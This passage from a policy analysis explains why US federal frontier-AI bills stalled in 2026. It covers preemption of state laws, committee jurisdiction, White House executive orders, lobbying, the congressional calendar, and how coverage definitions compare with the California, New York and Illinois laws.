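The 2026 act comes closest to regulating developers in section 1513. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the section requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for AI and apply it to contractors that develop or host AI. These requirements are conditions of doing business with the department, so a company can avoid them by no longer selling to it.

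The AI items in the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill for the 2027 act also concern the Defense Department's own use of AI. They include security standards for AI agents and a statutory review process for autonomous weapons. S. 4656, a separate bill on military AI, defines a "frontier" model as a large model that the Secretary of Defense designates as one. That approach suits a department deciding how to handle the models it uses. But in a law that could fine any developer, the Secretary's list would determine who had to comply, and companies would want to know the criteria in advance.

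### How far the main bills got

S. 3312, the Thune–Klobuchar bill, advanced further than any of the other bills. By the end it had eight sponsors, four from each party, all members of the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee voted to report the bill in July 2024 but did not do so until December 18, according to the record for the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). The bill could not go on the Senate's calendar until it was reported. That left 16 days in that Congress, including Christmas, for a Senate vote, a House vote and a signature.

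Thune became majority leader when the next Congress opened in January 2025, which gave him more control over the Senate's schedule than any other member. The Senate still hasn't voted on his bill's definitions.

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, went to the Commerce Committee after its introduction in September 2025, and LegisLetter's list showed no further action as of June 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later Representative Subramanyam was still pressing for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

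None of the other frontier or use-based bills got out of committee, and the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act appeared only in November and December 2026.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was probably not among the 11, because LegiScan still listed it as pending in committee in September. However, the article's subheading mentions a measure that sounds like it, requiring transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would amend the 2020 law that coordinates federal AI research, including its definition of "artificial intelligence".

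### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has divided supporters of AI legislation more openly than any other issue. Many companies and Republicans want one national set of rules, while many Democrats and safety groups would accept federal rules only if states could go further. A frontier bill needs support from both sides because most bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition in the Senate, and neither party has that many seats.

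Republican leaders first tried to preempt state AI laws without a detailed federal safety law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the 2026 defense act. MeriTalk reported that negotiators left it out, despite President Trump's support, after strong resistance from both parties.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 offered federal safety rules in return for a three-year freeze on some state AI laws. Roll Call reported that it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy models. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could still enforce the federal version of those standards, but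 state legislatures couldn't strengthen them.

The freeze would have covered far more companies than the draft regulated. The same document listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, among the laws the draft would displace. A startup with $2 million in revenue that trained a small image generator would have been free of AB 2013 for three years. It would also have had no federal frontier duties, because it was far below the draft's compute and revenue thresholds. The sponsors could have avoided this gap by displacing state rules only for the companies that the federal definition covered.

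House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". ARI had launched ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to the audits and the data developers would have to share. None of the three critics Roll Call quoted complained about the definition of a frontier developer.

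The sponsors narrowed the preemption in July. Trahan's November version went further and made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte did not sign on to that version. He may have had several reasons, since it changed more than preemption, but a federal minimum would give up the single national standard that he and many Republicans wanted.

This dispute explains the trouble with the 2026 drafts fairly well, but it is a much weaker explanation for the failure of S. 3312, which lapsed before any state had enacted a frontier AI law.

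### What the White House wants

President Trump has pressed for light, uniform rules. In a December 2025 executive order, he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In early June 2026, days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, he signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

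Under that order, the government already has its own definition of a frontier model. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), officials decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" using classified benchmarks of its advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can then agree to give the government limited access before release. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as treating such models as potential dual-use tools, like sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses.

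Developers couldn't train a model to score just below the threshold of a classified test, and officials could change the test as models improved. But it would be a poor basis for fines, because a company couldn't check whether it was covered before releasing a model. Congress would have to publish the test or have officials notify each developer individually.

The order also reduces the White House's need for a statute. If officials are preventing some releases, as ARI complained, they can already exert a good deal of pressure without one.

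The president wants Congress to preempt state laws, so he might sign a frontier bill that did so even if it required audits he didn't much like. The White House's position makes a bill without preemption harder to pass, since Congress might have to override a veto, but it doesn't explain why Congress hasn't sent him any frontier bill.

### Committees and their chairs

A committee chair decides which bills get a markup, so a bill's chances depend heavily on its first committee. S. 3312 had eight sponsors on the Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its Democratic chair, was willing to advance the bill. By the time S. 2938 reached the same committee, the chair was Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Earlier that month, Cruz had introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sat on the committee, so they couldn't argue for their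 bill there or offer it as an amendment to another bill.

The FRONTIER Act was better placed. Obernolte chaired the science committee's research and technology subcommittee, and Trahan sat on Energy and Commerce. But a bill that goes to two committees usually needs each to act on it or waive consideration, and each can ask for changes. This difficulty arises partly because the bill both regulates companies in interstate commerce and relies on the government's technical standards work.

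Some members of Congress have proposed a select committee on AI. It could hold hearings on questions now divided among several committees, and its staff could become expert in them. Whether it would help a bill pass depends on its powers, because select committees often can't report legislation. Without that power, any bill would still have to go through the regular committees.

Members who can't get a frontier bill through the Commerce Committee can offer AI provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act. But the Armed Services committees, which write that act, have jurisdiction over the military, so their provisions tend to cover the Defense Department and its contractors. This is one reason the enacted definitions apply to so few companies.

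### Companies and advocacy groups

The effect of lobbying is harder to judge because well-funded groups have pushed in opposite directions. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the state's frontier AI law. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

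OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals for federal rules, and Anthropic drafted a whole bill, so AI companies don't uniformly oppose a frontier law. The largest ones could easily pay for audits. The companies also want one standard to replace a growing number of state laws, which gives them a reason to support a bill. But for the same reason, they usually support the version that preempts state laws, which many Democrats and safety groups reject.

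Trahan accepted a three-year freeze in June but dropped the approach by November, under pressure from advertisements at home and from her own party, which had rejected the draft. Few members will want to sponsor the next compromise if the last one brought attacks from allies.

### The calendar in 2026

By September there was more interest in AI legislation than Congress had time for. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that regulation might not come quickly. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

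The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it late, on July 23, just before the August recess and about three months before the midterm elections. Even the defense bill met resistance that summer. An attempt to open debate on the Senate version failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It needed 60 votes. The House passed its version a week later by only 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran.

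House Republicans also arranged to attach the defense bill to the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that Trump had said he would sign nothing else until the voting bill reached him. A bill normally becomes law if the president leaves it unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays, but it can die without a veto if Congress adjourns before then. Because the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Trump could block a bill by not signing it if it reached him after about December 22.

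Lack of time is a good explanation for why bills introduced in the second half of 2026 haven't become law, but a weak one for S. 2938, which had 15 months. The House also found time to pass a related bill on September 16, on who pays for the extra power that data centers need, according to a story that ran alongside Saxena's.

### Whether the definitions themselves mattered

The wording of the coverage definitions does not appear to have been the main obstacle, because bills with different definitions fared similarly in Congress, and a definition that failed there did not have trouble elsewhere.

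| Text | Main coverage test | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | Use | Reached the Senate calendar; lapsed |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (2025) | Type of decision and company size | No floor vote |
| AI Civil Rights Act (2025) | Type of decision | No floor vote |
| S. 5616 | More than 10^26 operations, with conditions on purpose and access | Lapsed |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | No floor vote |
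| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10^26 operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | No floor vote |
| SB 1047, California | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Passed; vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 operations, with an upper tier by revenue | Law |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | Similar to SB 53 | Law |

The two California bills make the most useful comparison because the same legislature passed both and sent them to the same governor. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected partly to its coverage definition. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also leaves out those smaller models. The duties had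 changed much more than the definition. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, but it drops SB 1047's requirement that they be able to shut their models down.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Copying a definition that companies were already preparing to follow probably made agreement easier. The same definition was available to Congress, and the FRONTIER Act largely copied it.

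The states faced fewer political obstacles than Congress. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three, and none of the legislatures needs 60% of its members to end a debate. Preemption was also less of a problem. SB 53 displaces local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but California's cities had no major frontier laws for it to override. A federal law, by contrast, would override statutes that state legislators had just spent years passing.

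Three states are a small and atypical sample. The comparison shows that a definition based on 10^26 operations can become law when one party controls the government. The number of votes the same definition would get in a divided Senate is unknown, because no federal bill that uses it has come to a vote.

Definitions did matter in narrower disputes. Sacks's attack on Anthropic's draft was largely about its threshold of 10^25. The size of the group a federal bill covers also affects what states lose through preemption, as the AB 2013 example shows. Congress passed the AGI committee and the theft guidance only after earlier definitions had been dropped, which may mean that members found it easier to agree on vague terms. Sponsors of a bill with daily fines can't rely on vague terms, because they need wording that a company can apply and a court can enforce.

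Disagreements over definitions probably did less to block these bills than disagreements over preemption, because definitions are easier to compromise on. Sponsors who disagree about a threshold can choose a number in between, add a revenue test or let an official revise it later. Whether California may have a stricter law is harder to compromise on. One attempt, a three-year freeze, satisfied neither Carson's group nor many Democrats.

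### What happens in January 2027

The pending bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The most likely starting points for the next Congress are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, since all three are still under active discussion.

Democrats take control of Congress that month, after winning the midterms. They will choose the committee chairs, so a frontier bill is more likely to get a markup, and bills that leave state laws in place should have a better chance in committee. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws.

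To become law, a frontier bill will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. It will also need either Trump's acceptance or enough votes to override his veto, and he remains president until January 2029. Republicans can therefore keep asking for preemption in exchange for their votes. Democrats will have less reason to agree as more states pass laws. New York's takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress opens.
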